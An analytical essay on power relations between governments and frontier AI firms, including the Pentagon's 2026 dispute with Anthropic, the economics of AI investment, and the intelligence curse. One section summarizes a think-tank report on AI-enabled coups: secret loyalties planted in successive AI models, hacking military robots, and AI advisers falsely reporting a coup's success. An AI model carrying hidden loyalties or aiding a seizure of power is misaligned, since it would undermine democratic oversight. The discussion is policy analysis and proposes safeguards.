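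Comparing a firm's market value with a country's GDP is like comparing the price of one person's house with another person's salary. A share price reflects all the profits investors expect in future. Anthropic's market value in early December was about 24 times its revenue run rate, so using yearly revenue instead would make the firm look about 24 times smaller. Even revenue overstates the firm's size relative to GDP, because GDP leaves out what companies buy from one another to make their products, and Anthropic buys an enormous amount of computing.

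In February 2026, OpenAI researchers quoted by Segal called it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. Both figures measure spending, so they can be compared directly, but the private total is divided among rival companies and no one person controls it. Barkett treats the firms as having some of a state's authority but accepts that they lack a state's democratic mandate, territory and power to coerce.

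A high valuation also does not protect a firm from the state. Thomas Wright of the Brookings Institution warned in GZERO Media (2026) that officials could "ruin your company and burn it to the ground" with a supply-chain-risk designation. Anthropic avoided that outcome with the help of a court ruling, which a much smaller company with a good legal case could also have won.

Competition limits what the firms can do with their combined size. Soon after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, OpenAI signed an agreement that allowed any "lawful purpose", according to ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* (2026). If every frontier firm had refused the Pentagon's terms, the armed forces would have had to accept the firms' conditions or use worse models.

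A defender of Lindblom can reply that structural power does not require firms to cooperate. Investors who have never met can all cut their spending after the same tax rise. Rivalry therefore weakens the firms most when a government wants a product that any of them could supply, and much less when it is considering a policy that would make all of them invest less.

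## The case that governments and firms are merging into one bloc

Some observers think governments and AI firms are on the same side, so it is a mistake to ask which is winning. Technology executives sat in the front row at Donald Trump's second inauguration in January 2025. The think tank Common Wealth, in *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), sees them as part of a ruling coalition that can subdue nearly every organisation and country dependent on its technology. If so, those outside the coalition are losing power, such as ordinary citizens, smaller companies and foreign governments.

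People who take this view disagree about whether the coalition is held together by shared aims, personal favours, or a very small group's control of the technology. A coalition built on shared aims should survive a change of president, but one built on favours to a particular president might not.

### Shared aims

In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Stanford researchers Singh and Reuel (2025) object to treating the relationship between governments and firms as zero-sum. They sort actions by which side acts and whether the action strengthens or weakens the other, and give one main example of each kind.

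| Who acts | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | weakens a state | Russian operators used Meta's platforms to interfere in the 2016 American election |
| State | weakens firms | The European Union set rules for large platforms, with fines of up to 6 per cent of annual turnover |
| Firm | strengthens a state | DeepSeek censors political topics and its models run in Chinese government services |
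| State | strengthens firms | Trump repealed Joe Biden's AI safety order and promoted Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure |

States can also strengthen firms by shielding them from competition law or giving them priority for chips and electricity. Firms can in turn provide states with surveillance tools, weapons and economic growth.

Only half of these examples look like an alliance, and DeepSeek is a doubtful example. Chinese law requires its answers to match "core socialist values", so DeepSeek may censor them simply to obey the law, as people who think governments hold final authority would expect. Singh and Reuel also do not measure how much power anyone gained or lost. They point out that the effects can change over time. A firm that helps a government watch its citizens strengthens that government at first, but the government may later be unable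 to rule without the firm's technology.

People also move between governments and firms. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, was previously the Pentagon's acting head of policy and worked on President Biden's National Security Council staff, according to Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Someone with that career knows what defence officials want and how to sell to them. But she worked for the Biden administration, so her move does not show that OpenAI and the Trump administration have the same aims.

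### Personal favours

Goddard and Newman (2025), in *Further Back to the Future*, think national interest explains the Trump administration's foreign policy poorly. The administration has threatened allies such as Canada and Denmark while seeking deals with Russia and China. They think its policy more closely resembles the politics of Europe's royal dynasties, such as the Habsburgs, who relied on the Fugger bank for money. They call the modern version neo-royalism.

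In a neo-royalist order, power belongs to a clique, a small closed network around one ruler who claims unlimited authority. Goddard and Newman describe Trump's clique as his family, loyal officials and very rich capitalists, including the technology investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen. Everyone else gives tribute, in money or flattery, in return for protection. Qatar's royal family gave Trump a luxury aircraft. Vietnam reportedly let the Trump Organization skip the usual permit process for a $1.5 billion property development. Nvidia agreed to give the American government 15 per cent of its revenue from certain chip sales in exchange for better access to China.

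Threats are essential to this system because they make people want protection. A tariff on everyone gives each chief executive a reason to ask for an exemption, and a company that gets one stays dependent on the president, who can take it away.

However, the payments differ. Nvidia's money was meant for the government, while the Vietnamese project benefits the president's family business. A payment to the government could be an ordinary hard bargain on behalf of taxpayers. One way to tell is to check whether any company could get the same terms by meeting published conditions, or only one that had pleased the president.

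Goddard and Newman present neo-royalism as a simplified model and do not predict that it will prevail. Their examples include Nvidia, a supplier, but no frontier AI firm. Good Authority's *The new neo-royalist world order* (2025) illustrates their argument with a White House dinner that November, where Trump hosted the Saudi crown prince and technology, media and sports elites. The guest list shows who had access to the president, but not what they got from him.

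### A few people with advanced AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) considers how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. The most likely culprits are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. The danger depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. The systems available when the report appeared were far from that level.

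Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them might refuse an order. AI could do their jobs without refusing. Forethought therefore worries about AI that openly obeys one leader above the law, AI with a hidden loyalty to one person, and a situation in which only a few people can use the most powerful systems. It describes several ways in which these could lead to a coup:

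- A president could order autonomous weapons to seize the capital, if their designers had trained them to put his orders above the law.
- A lab's chief executive could hide a loyalty in one generation of AI, which would build it into the next, until armies were using disloyal systems without knowing it.
- Someone with much better hacking tools than anyone else could disable some military robots and take control of the rest.
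- A company with automated factories could secretly build an army of its own.
- A head of state could use AI to win elections, watch opponents and find legal loopholes, removing the checks on his power one by one.
- Military officers could hack the AI that advises the armed forces and make it tell everyone that a coup had already succeeded.

The plotters would not need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened.

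Forethought thinks combining governments and firms in a single national project would make a coup easier. No rival lab would have the skill to check the project's models for hidden loyalties, and the armed forces would depend on a single supplier. This is a serious drawback of the government project that Aschenbrenner predicted. However, Forethought does not claim that governments and firms are conspiring, and in some of its scenarios a chief executive overthrows the government.

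Its proposed safeguards are mostly meant to ensure that several groups can stop one another. Armed forces should buy AI from several independent developers, and no one person should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Government AI should not serve a party's interests. Labs should have strong independent boards, protect whistleblowers, and tell auditors and legislators from all major parties what their most powerful models can do, including models that only their own staff use.

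Contracts between governments and firms should also let each side veto especially dangerous uses. Fried sees a supplier's power to suspend service as a weak point in a military operation, but Forethought would see it as protection against a coup. However, one firm's veto achieves little if a rival will sell a similar product without one, as OpenAI did after Anthropic insisted on limits.

Sharing AI more widely has its own risks. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that as hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos spread, smaller groups will be able to cause disruption at a critical moment. Forethought proposes giving such tools first to the people who secure critical systems, and releasing them more widely only after those systems are safe.

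### From Eisenhower to the race with China

The fear of an alliance between the state and its suppliers is older than AI. On 17 January 1961, three days before leaving office, President Dwight Eisenhower warned Americans about the "military-industrial complex". He explained that until the Second World War the United States had no separate arms industry, because civilian manufacturers could make weapons when necessary. The Cold War had created a permanent one, alongside a defence establishment of three and a half million people.

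Eisenhower, a former general, thought the country needed the arms industry. But he feared its "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought", according to the transcript in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*. "Unsought" implies that the alliance between the military and the industry could distort policy without anyone plotting, as when a town that depends on a bomber factory wants more bombers. He also warned that policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite", and that scholars could become too dependent on federal money.

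President Biden warned of a "tech-industrial complex" in his farewell address in January 2025, as reported in PBS NewsHour's *Biden’s final speech from the White House warns of an ultra-wealthy oligarchy* (2025). Michigan Public (2025) noted the deliberate echo of Eisenhower's 1961 farewell address. The federal government was then paying for a growing share of research, but the money now comes from elsewhere. The economist Rikap (2024), in *The US National Security State and Big Tech*, argues that American security agencies planned innovation until the 1990s and that large technology firms have since taken over the planning of AI. A maker of bombers has few customers other than governments, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can sell to almost anyone, so they depend less on the Pentagon than the companies Eisenhower had in mind.

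China gives today's complex its reason to exist, as the Soviet Union did for Eisenhower's. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. OpenAI told the American government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. A month earlier, Vice President JD Vance had warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation also cited China. The House of Representatives passed the ban that May, but it did not become law. *The Need for Tech Regulation Beyond U.S.-China Rivalry* (Thibaut, 2025) reports that technology executives have used the same argument against antitrust action.

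Abiri thinks dropping safety rules achieves very little. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so any lead gained this way may soon disappear while the dangers remain. Clear rules can also attract investment by reducing uncertainty. By contrast, *Tip of the Iceberg* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, warns that taxes, fines and break-ups could leave today's technology giants looking like Kodak or Xerox within a decade or two, which would weaken national security. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues, however, that protecting a few giants reduces competition and leaves the armed forces dependent on a small number of contractors.

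Abiri believes the argument persists because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story. But people who sincerely feared China would make the same speeches. Cases where fear of China and profit favor different policies are better evidence. In March 2025 no major technology company dared to suggest selling China the leading American AI hardware, according to Phenomenal World (2025). By October the administration had abruptly changed its export policy, and technology executives were looking for more sales abroad. This suggests that security mattered less once it conflicted with sales. But Phenomenal World also notes that the old restrictions may have encouraged Chinese innovation, which would be a security reason to relax them.

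Security can also be a reason to restrain a firm, as it was when the government used an export control against Anthropic in June 2026.

### Allies who fight

The obvious objection to the merger view is the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, since allies do not usually try to ruin each other.

Common Wealth replies that the relationship is both close and full of conflict, and that this is part of how the United States develops technology. Rikap calls the two sides "frenemies". They can argue over terms for years even though both want the relationship to continue. There is good evidence for this view. The armed forces were relying on Claude even as the Pentagon penalised its maker, Anthropic, and the June cut-off reportedly ended in a deal that brought the company and the government closer.

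The dispute fits neo-royalism less well. Under that theory, a punished company would try to win back the ruler's favour, but Anthropic sued and won. A judge can cancel the president's penalties, so the president's authority is not unlimited. OpenAI's behaviour fits better, since it accepted the Pentagon's terms soon after Anthropic had refused them. But this also shows that the firms are not a single ally, because one can profit from another's dispute with the government.

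The reply that conflict is bargaining between allies also risks making the merger view untestable, because both cooperation and conflict would then support it. To be testable, the view should predict that neither side will let a dispute permanently end the relationship, and that outsiders will bear much of the burden of any settlement. A lasting ban on a leading firm's models, or strict rules that Congress passed despite united opposition from the firms and the president, would be strong evidence against it. Neither had happened by early December 2026.

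### Where the three views disagree

Many of the same facts fit all three views, so the useful evidence comes from questions on which they predict different things.

| Question | Governments keep the last word | Firms have outgrown governments | The two are merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs whom? | Firms need the state's land, power and legal protection more than it needs any one firm. | Governments increasingly need the firms' investment and knowledge. | Each needs the other too much to end the relationship. |
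| Does coercion work? | A firm that resists a determined government eventually gives way. | Firms find ways round orders, or officials back down for fear of the cost. | Threats change the terms of a deal, and both sides carry on working together. |
| Does ownership bring control? | Shares can add to the state's control, but it can command a firm without them. | Founders keep control, and the state gets money at most. | Shares give the state a reason to protect the firm's profits. |
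| Who writes the rules? | Officials do, and firms obey rules they dislike. | Firms do, because officials depend on their expertise and investment. | Officials and leading firms write them together, at the expense of outsiders. |
| Does history repeat? | Yes. States eventually tame or absorb powerful companies. | No. AI firms have sources of power that earlier companies lacked. | Yes. States and favoured companies protect each other, often for decades. |

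## What governments and firms need from each other

When governments and AI firms bargain, the side that could more easily do without the other has leverage, just as a tenant with three other flats to choose from can ask for a lower rent. How much leverage it has depends on what each side would lose if the other withdrew and how soon each could find a substitute.

### What the firms need

Data centres need electricity and building permits, and both have become harder to get. After the Democrats' sweeping wins in the November 2026 midterm elections, economists and investors expect construction to slow and cost more, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. Some opponents want a temporary ban on new sites, while others would accept milder limits. Work will probably continue wherever a company already has its permits, so officials have the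 most leverage over projects still waiting for approval, though a company that one state turns away can try another.

The firms have fewer alternatives to what the federal government controls. They import most of their equipment, and AI-related goods made up 23 per cent of all American imports in 2025, up from 15 per cent in 2023. The Trump administration has largely exempted these goods from its broad tariffs (Axios, *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, 2026), but the government could end that exemption. A firm that moved its computing abroad to avoid the tariffs would often need an export licence for the chips.

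Visas matter because many AI researchers are foreign. Segal writes that the United States attracts the most talented people in the field, but China trains close to half of the world's top researchers. An American lab that could hire only Americans would lose many of its best candidates.

The firms also rely on American courts to protect their contracts and trade secrets, and on American diplomats to object when another country plans to tax or restrict them. But the government's involvement can drive away foreign customers. Segal warns that if Washington politicises its relationship with the firms, other countries may come to mistrust American technology and adopt less of it.

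### Would the government rescue OpenAI?

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that the firm was looking for support from banks, private equity and "maybe even governmental" sources, as quoted in ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers*. She described a federal "backstop", or guarantee, for the loans that pay for AI chips. Taxpayers would repay the lenders if OpenAI could not, so the lenders would take less risk and charge less interest. Egypt Independent quoted her as saying the guarantee would "really drop the cost of the financing" and let the company borrow more against the same equipment.

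She withdrew the idea that evening in a post quoted in Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*: "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments." She said the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". She now argued that American strength in technology requires "the private sector and government playing their part" (Wheeler, 2025, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*). That wording could cover almost any kind of help short of a guarantee. Sam Altman then wrote that governments should not pick winners or losers.

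The White House adviser David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that the country had several leading AI companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. He thought the government should make permits and power generation easier to get and leave the financing to investors, Storyboard18 reported. The Senate Banking Committee published a letter to White House officials that month raising the possibility that OpenAI was following "a deliberate strategy to entangle itself" with the government and the economy so that Washington would have to rescue it.

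In *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, Albergotti (2025) argues that the comparison with banks is wrong, because technology companies fail all the time and nobody treats them as too big to fail. His argument is persuasive if OpenAI fails because its products are worse than Anthropic's, since its customers would switch and a rival could take over its data centres cheaply. It is much less persuasive if OpenAI fails because investors have stopped believing in AI. Its rivals would be short of money too, and nobody would want the data centres. Sacks's promise is easy to keep in the first case, but in the second the government would be deciding whether to let a large part of the stock market fall.

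The episode shows that a senior executive saw the value of a public guarantee, and that the idea was unpopular enough for the firm to drop it within hours. It doesn't show that OpenAI planned to make itself impossible to abandon. A government might still rescue an AI firm without a prior promise, since governments decide on most rescues during a crisis.

### What governments need

Armed forces and intelligence agencies need the best models they can get, particularly for finding weaknesses in software before an enemy does. The American government can replace one supplier fairly easily, as it did when OpenAI accepted terms that Anthropic had refused, but it would struggle to replace all of them. Open models, which anyone can download and run, are an alternative, but many of the good ones come from China, and the American military is unlikely to want to depend on them.

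The economic side of the dependence is easier to measure, though economists have disagreed widely about the figures. The main difficulty is accounting for imports. When Amazon buys $1 million of servers from Taiwan, statisticians add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million for imports, so the purchase adds nothing to American GDP.

In September 2025 the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that without investment in data centres and information technology, the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 per cent in the first half of that year. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*, reported this as a sign that technology was responsible for almost all growth. By February 2026, according to Ovide (2026) in *Economists debate AI’s impact on US GDP growth*, some economists credited technology with half or more of 2025's growth, while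 others thought it had added very little.

Furman's later estimate is far lower. His first calculation simply left out the technology categories. For his second, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to simulate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. Assuming that 75 per cent of the extra spending went on imports, he estimated that the construction and equipment had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026. When he included the rise in share prices that came with the boom, the effect doubled to 0.6 per cent and unemployment was about 0.3 percentage points lower. He stresses that this is one model and "not the definitive truth".

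Other full-year estimates are close to his. Capital Economics, a research firm quoted by CBS News, thinks AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025 and will add about the same in 2026. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimates 0.4 points for 2025 and forecasts a similar amount this year.

Single quarters vary much more, because companies import equipment in bursts. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen added up spending on software, data centres, power and computers, then subtracted net imports of computer equipment. Axios reports that by this method AI contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 per cent annual growth rate in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.14 points in the quarter before. In the third quarter of 2026 the economy grew at a rate of 4.3 per cent, according to BEA's *GDP (Second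 Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But AI investment and AI imports roughly cancelled out, as the economist Menzie Chinn shows in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

The boom also has drawbacks that give some officials a reason to want less of it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reports that it has pushed up prices enough to raise headline inflation. Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. Spending on building factories fell by 22 per cent in a year. AI probably did not cause all of that fall, but data centres compete with factories for builders and loans, so a senator whose state hoped for a car plant might not mind if data-centre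 construction slowed.

The government is most exposed through share prices. Furman reports that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) reports that seven technology giants now make up roughly a third of the S&P 500, an index of the largest American-listed companies, up from just over a fifth in 2022. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the stock market when Zuckerman wrote, so a government that worries about share prices has at least as much reason to protect the labs' suppliers as the labs themselves.

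Tax revenue gives the labs limited influence over governments. OpenAI and Anthropic both made operating losses in the third quarter, and a company without profits owes little or no corporate income tax. For now, the tax comes mainly from their employees, investors who sell shares at a gain, and profitable companies such as Google and Nvidia.

### What would happen if they spent a third less?

After their first-quarter results in 2026, Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion during the year, according to Tom's Hardware. Other totals differ because they cover other companies or later plans. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, for instance, cites an estimate of $755 billion for the five largest cloud companies. Cutting the four firms' planned investment by a third would have reduced it by about $242 billion.

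Furman equates $840 billion with about 2.5 per cent of GDP, which implies an economy of roughly $33.6 trillion. The calculation below uses that figure and Furman's assumption about imports, and it assumes that the four firms spend all the money in the United States. The scenario for share prices comes from *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, by Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute. In that scenario, American households lose $10 trillion in the stock market and cut their yearly spending by 2 per cent of that loss.

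| Step | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Planned spending of the four firms | $725 billion | 2.2% |
| A cut of one third | $242 billion | 0.7% |
| The part of the cut that would have gone on American goods and work (25%) | $60 billion | 0.2% |
| Lower consumer spending after a $10 trillion fall in share prices | $200 billion | 0.6% |
| Both effects together | $260 billion | 0.8% |

The direct loss is small because most of the cut falls on foreign manufacturers. If share prices fall as well, the loss is about four times as large. The $10 trillion figure is the least certain, because nobody knows how investors would react to such a cut. The direct loss is also an overestimate, because the firms spend some of their money abroad and on things other than AI. But the calculation leaves out the drop in spending by builders who would lose their jobs.

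It also leaves out the Federal Reserve, which would probably lower interest rates. Furman's model, which includes that response, predicts that if the boom ended and AI stocks lost all their gains, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after. Capital Economics is more pessimistic. Its chief North America economist, Stephen Brown, told CBS News that a 20 per cent fall in the S&P 500 would turn a half-point boost to growth into a half-point drag. He would expect a sharp slowdown but no recession.

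So the American economy could survive without the boom, though a president facing an election might not want to test that. Microsoft could not use a spending cut as a threat on its own, because Amazon and Google would take its customers. A slump may also come for reasons unrelated to policy. Brown thinks that spending on this scale would make sense only if the major AI companies earned $2 trillion a year by the early 2030s, which he considers very unlikely. If spending falls, the firms will be tempted to blame recent regulation.

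### The intelligence curse

Most of the American government's money now comes from people who work. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The intelligence curse*, ask what would happen if it came from AI instead. They start from the resource curse, the tendency of governments in countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. A king who can pay his soldiers with oil money doesn't need to tax farmers, so he doesn't have to offer them anything in return.

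Drago and Laine think advanced AI could weaken ordinary people's political power in any country. States and companies have invested in ordinary people because they needed their work, and people who were needed could demand a say in politics. If AI did most of the work that mattered to the economy and the army, the people in charge would have much less reason to pay for schools or listen to voters. This could happen without any cruelty on their part if they kept spending money where it brought the greatest return, which would be on chips and power stations.

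Some resource-rich countries have avoided the resource curse. Norway has put its oil revenue into a public wealth fund since 1990. Zuckerman values the fund at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, and Norwegians still choose their government in free elections. Botswana depends heavily on diamonds but has held regular elections since independence in 1966. In 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed since independence.

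A fund alone does not make a government accountable. Kuwait set one up in the 1950s, decades before Norway did, and its emir suspended the elected parliament in 2024. Norway probably benefited most from already being a stable democracy when it found oil in the late 1960s. That is encouraging for today's democracies, which would also have elections and courts in place before any AI money arrived.

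But these countries test only half of the argument. Oil gave Norway's government another source of money without making Norwegians' work worthless. They still ran the hospitals, paid income tax and could go on strike. Drago and Laine worry about a state that needs neither its citizens' taxes nor their labour. No such state has ever existed, so Norway's example can't show that democracy would survive in one.

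AI also differs from oil in that private companies own the leading models, whereas most oil states own the oil under their land. A government that depended on payments from three or four AI firms would have less reason to please its citizens and more to please a few executives. It could still tax those executives harder or take over their companies, but that would risk its own income.

The United States is a long way from this situation. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effects on employment and productivity have been small so far. *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*, in The National Memo, may describe a faint early sign of it. After inflation, total wages rose by only 0.6 per cent over a year, yet consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8 per cent in the third quarter. The article attributes much of the difference to richer households spending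 their stock market gains. If growth depends on shareholders' spending, officials have a reason to look after shareholders first. Voters still have influence, though, and companies are now waiting for data centre permits as a result.

### Suppliers and investors

A frontier AI firm can also be vulnerable to other companies' decisions. When its newest chips are scarce, Nvidia could supply a rival first. Google designs its own AI chips and supplies them to Anthropic, so both have an alternative to Nvidia, but they still depend on TSMC, which manufactures the most advanced chips for nearly all designers and has no good substitute. Memory is another bottleneck. Soto and colleagues note that two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70 per cent of the world's main type of computer memory.

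These suppliers would rarely gain from refusing to sell. Nvidia depends on a few very large customers and holds shares in Anthropic, so ruining Anthropic would reduce both its sales and the value of its shares. Nvidia is more likely to use a shortage to raise prices or ask for better terms. Governments can do more damage by ordering suppliers to cut off a lab's chips, as Washington did to Huawei. TSMC has strong reasons to comply with an American order because Taiwan relies on American military support.

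The cloud companies have more direct power over the labs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent them computers, sell the labs' models to businesses, and own shares in some of them. In the spring of 2025, according to the AI Now Institute, Microsoft was entitled to 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, had access to its technology, and could in effect block its plan to become a for-profit company. OpenAI was also paying Microsoft more than $1 billion a year for services. But OpenAI's board could invoke a clause that would cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most advanced technology, and OpenAI officials had reportedly proposed using it.

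The two companies have since renegotiated, but the basic problem remains for any lab that rents its computers. A host that stopped serving Anthropic could interrupt its business within days, far faster than a new law could. Anthropic lowers this risk by using several hosts. The hosts also need the labs, since much of the demand for their new data centres comes from AI. A lab can probably bargain better with three cloud companies than with the federal government, because it can leave any one of the three.

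Foreign states have a smaller share of this power through their investment funds. MGX, a fund backed by Abu Dhabi's government, was one of the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture. Qatar's and Singapore's state funds took part in a funding round that Anthropic announced in September 2025. These funds can withhold further investment, which matters more to OpenAI, which was still trying to complete a round in early December 2026, than to Anthropic, which can now sell shares to the public. They can also threaten to sell the shares they already own. A sale might lower the share price, but the data centres would keep running. The American government can block foreign investments on security grounds, so the funds also need its goodwill.

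## Can a government compel a firm that refuses?

Three episodes in 2026 show how far the American government could compel an unwilling frontier AI firm. In February, the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop two conditions from its contract. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of two new models. In the third, President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to new models, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

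The Pentagon used its leverage as a customer, the Commerce Department issued a legal order, and in the third episode officials mostly made requests. Anthropic faced the first two within four months under the same administration, so they are easier to compare than most disputes between states and companies.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of how they fell out with the company, and most of the facts it sets out were undisputed. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support top-secret work. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let military customers use Claude for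 foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but its terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and insisted on a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that surveillance law had not caught up with the technology. American agencies can already buy location records from data brokers without a warrant, for example, and an AI system could study everyone in them, which no agency has enough analysts to do. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept his terms.

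Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

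Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

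Federal agencies obeyed Trump within hours. The government's personnel office blocked Claude that day, and State Department officials told colleagues to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible. Trump could not make Anthropic sign as easily as he could direct his own administration.

### The threat to make Anthropic work for the Pentagon

Hegseth made two conflicting threats, to shut Anthropic out of military work and to force it to continue that work.

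A supplier that wilfully refuses a priority order under the Defense Production Act commits a crime. Officials have usually used the act to get more of a product or get it sooner. President Biden also relied on it in 2023 to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. Hegseth wanted a product Anthropic already sold, but without the company's conditions.

It is unclear whether the law allows that. The Commerce Department's rules under the act normally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale or wants something the supplier does not make. Anthropic could have argued that the two limits were regular terms, since its policy for military customers had always included them. But the rules also let Commerce direct a supplier to accept an order it could otherwise reject. No judge has ruled on the question because Hegseth never carried out the threat.

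If he had, it would have worked at first. The limits on the Pentagon's version of Claude were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and could not switch it off, so the Pentagon could have ignored the limits without help from the company's staff. It would have needed their help to get the next model and to remove any refusals trained into the current one.

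The threat later weakened the government's case in court, where Lin pointed out that it was strange to treat a company essential to national security as a potential saboteur.

### What Anthropic stood to lose

The contract itself was worth very little to Anthropic. AP's *What to know about the clash between the Pentagon and Anthropic* put the company's projected revenue for 2026 at $14 billion. The full $200 million would have been about 1.4 per cent of that if the Pentagon had spent it in a single year, or about 0.7 per cent a year if spread evenly over two. The projection was also far too low, since Anthropic took in more than $14 billion in the third quarter alone.

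The ban on dealing with military contractors was much more dangerous to Anthropic. The company told the court that the government's measures could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would have been ten times the value of the whole contract. Taken literally, Hegseth's order would also have stopped Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are Pentagon contractors, from renting Anthropic the computers that run Claude.

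Government lawyers soon described the directives more narrowly. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the court that contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers. Under this designation, a contractor could use an ordinary Claude licence to write software for a military system. The government eventually conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to forbid all business with Anthropic.

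By then, more than a hundred worried business customers had already contacted Anthropic about the order. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, even though that work did not involve weapons. Lawyers were advising military contractors to reconsider their ties to Anthropic. This was sensible even if the order was illegal, because the Pentagon could quietly pass over contractors that kept those ties when it awarded future contracts, and nobody would be able to prove why.

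On 26 March, four weeks after the ultimatum expired, Lin suspended the measures before her. Anthropic, which investors had recently valued at $380 billion, could easily survive four weeks. A small lab with the same legal rights might have run out of customers or money before a judge could help. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that a company cannot recover damages from the government for this kind of harm, even if it eventually wins.

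### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252 is a military procurement law, and Anthropic challenged that designation in a federal trial court in California. Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers purchasing across the government. Challenges under it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. That court's September ruling therefore concerned a separate case and did not overturn Lin's.

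| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert it | sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Ruling | unlawful, 27 August | lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Still in force in mid-November 2026 | no | yes |

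Lin read the law in the California case as a defence against hidden attacks, such as malicious code that a foreign spy agency slips into a product. Anthropic had argued openly with the Pentagon about a contract, which did not make it an adversary planning sabotage.

She also thought the Pentagon had worked backwards from its conclusion. Its justification was a four-page memo dated three days after Hegseth announced the designation. In it, Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic, warned that the company could disable Claude during a military operation. When Anthropic showed that it had no access to models once the military was running them, the government argued instead that the company might poison a future version, which any software supplier could do. The Pentagon had also skipped steps that Congress requires, including explaining why milder measures would not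 work. The day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a security risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract to say "we are very close here".

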